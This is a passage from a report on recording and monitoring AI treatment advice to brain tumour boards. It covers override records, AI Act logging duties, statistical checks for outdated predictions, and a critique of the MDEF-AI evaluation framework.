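| Inputs | Age, tumour size, MRI of 9 May; steroid dose missing | Shows whether the model had wrong or incomplete facts |
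| Board's first view | Radiosurgery preferred, surgery acceptable | Shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind |
| AI advice | Surgery | Preserves what the board saw |
| Stated uncertainty | Difference of 4 points, interval −9 to +17 | Shows how strong the recommendation was |
| Board's decision | Radiosurgery | Records whether the board followed the advice |
| Reason for override | Tumour borders the area that controls the right hand, which is not an input | Gives the developers something to investigate |
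| Treatment given | Radiosurgery on 2 June | Patients may decline the board's advice |
| Outcome | Tumour control, hand function and complications at 3, 12 and 24 months | Lets the hospital check the predictions |

The software can fill in the first two entries, the advice and its uncertainty. The board has to write its first view before it opens the recommendation, and its reasons before anyone knows the outcome. If someone later finds a mistake, they should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place. "Clinical judgement" is too vague a reason, because developers can't learn from it what the model missed.

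For a chatbot, the hospital should save the full prompt and answer, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. It must also record the date, because the company may update the model without changing its name. If the chatbot searched the web, the record should include the pages it used.

The AI Act will require some of this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and under Article 26, hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties also start in August 2028 for medical devices. That minimum of six months is too short, since the prediction in the example concerns tumour control at two years. Automatic logs also won't contain the board's reasons or the patient's outcome unless someone enters them.

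### What monitoring can learn from the records

Hospitals can use the records to check whether the predictions are still accurate for the treatment each patient received. Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk of regrowth within a year of surgery, and a hospital then starts using the radioactive tiles from the ROADS trial. At that risk, seven or eight of its next 50 surgical patients would be expected to have regrowth. If only one did, the model would almost certainly be out of date, because a result that low would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the risk were still 15%.

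Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If the true risk were 20%, the hospital would expect ten cases of regrowth among the 50 patients. Even if the true risk were 15%, it would see ten or more cases about one time in five. Hospitals that use the same version of a model could pool their records to find smaller errors sooner, but they would still have to wait at least a year after treatment for results.

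The override rate is available immediately but hard to interpret. If it rises from 10% to 30%, the model may have become worse, the hospital may be seeing different patients, or a new surgeon may distrust the software. A fall could mean the model has improved or doctors have stopped checking it. The written reasons help distinguish these possibilities. If doctors write in eight of ten overrides that the tumour borders an important area of the brain, the developers should probably add that fact to the inputs.

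Records cannot show what would have happened under the rejected treatment. In another invented example, a model recommends surgery for 200 patients. The board agrees for 150 and chooses radiosurgery for the other 50. At two years, the tumour is under control in 126 of the surgery patients (84%) and 36 of the radiosurgery patients (72%). This 12-point gap does not establish that the overrides did harm, because the board may have overridden the model where tumours were especially hard to remove. If surgery would have controlled only 65% of those 50 tumours, the overrides improved tumour control.

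Nobody can observe that 65%, because none of the 50 patients had surgery. Comparing only patients for whom the board initially accepted both treatments would be fairer, but would not remove confounding by indication.

A widely followed model can also spoil the data needed to improve it. If it always recommends surgery for a certain kind of tumour and boards always agree, the hospital will soon have no recent radiosurgery patients with that tumour, so developers who retrain the model will have nothing to compare surgery with. Justified overrides therefore provide useful data, as long as the hospital records the reasons.

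### MDEF-AI

*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes a broader framework, developed from 52 publications, for evaluating AI advice after a hospital has introduced it. Its core is a chain of five parts: the system's characteristics, how clinicians interact with it, how they respond, the quality of their decisions, and patient safety. An evaluator would measure each part. For a tumour board, the measures could be the accuracy of the predictions, how often members follow wrong advice, how often they override the AI, whether decisions match guidelines, and how many patients come to harm.

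The framework also covers conditions that could affect every part of the chain, such as urgency, clinicians' experience, staff training and the mix of patients. It includes three feedback loops. In the short term, clinicians adjust their trust in the system according to how it performs. Over a longer period, the hospital changes how it uses the system in response to the results. In the long term, clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise.

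Karraz and Shahin use the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. If software that normally flags unstable spines shows no alert, a doctor may look less carefully for instability. They argue that such errors don't appear in incident reports, because the system produced nothing to log, and that asking doctors to make their own judgement before consulting the AI can't prevent them.

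Both claims seem too strong for a tumour board. A hospital can log every run, including those without an alert, and the board can record its own view of stability in every case before it opens the software. In Karraz and Shahin's example, radiologists have to judge independently only when the AI flags something, but that requirement could easily be extended to every case. The effect is still plausible, given the cancers that radiologists missed in the mammogram study.

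MDEF-AI has not been tested in practice. Karraz and Shahin collected no data from patients or clinicians, and they present the links in the framework as propositions for others to test. The framework is not specific to cancer, and some of its measures, such as how often doctors follow wrong advice, would be difficult to apply to a choice between surgery and radiosurgery when nobody knows which was right. A hospital could still use it as a checklist of what to monitor, starting with the measures its records already support, such as override rates, missing inputs and outcomes after the treatment given.
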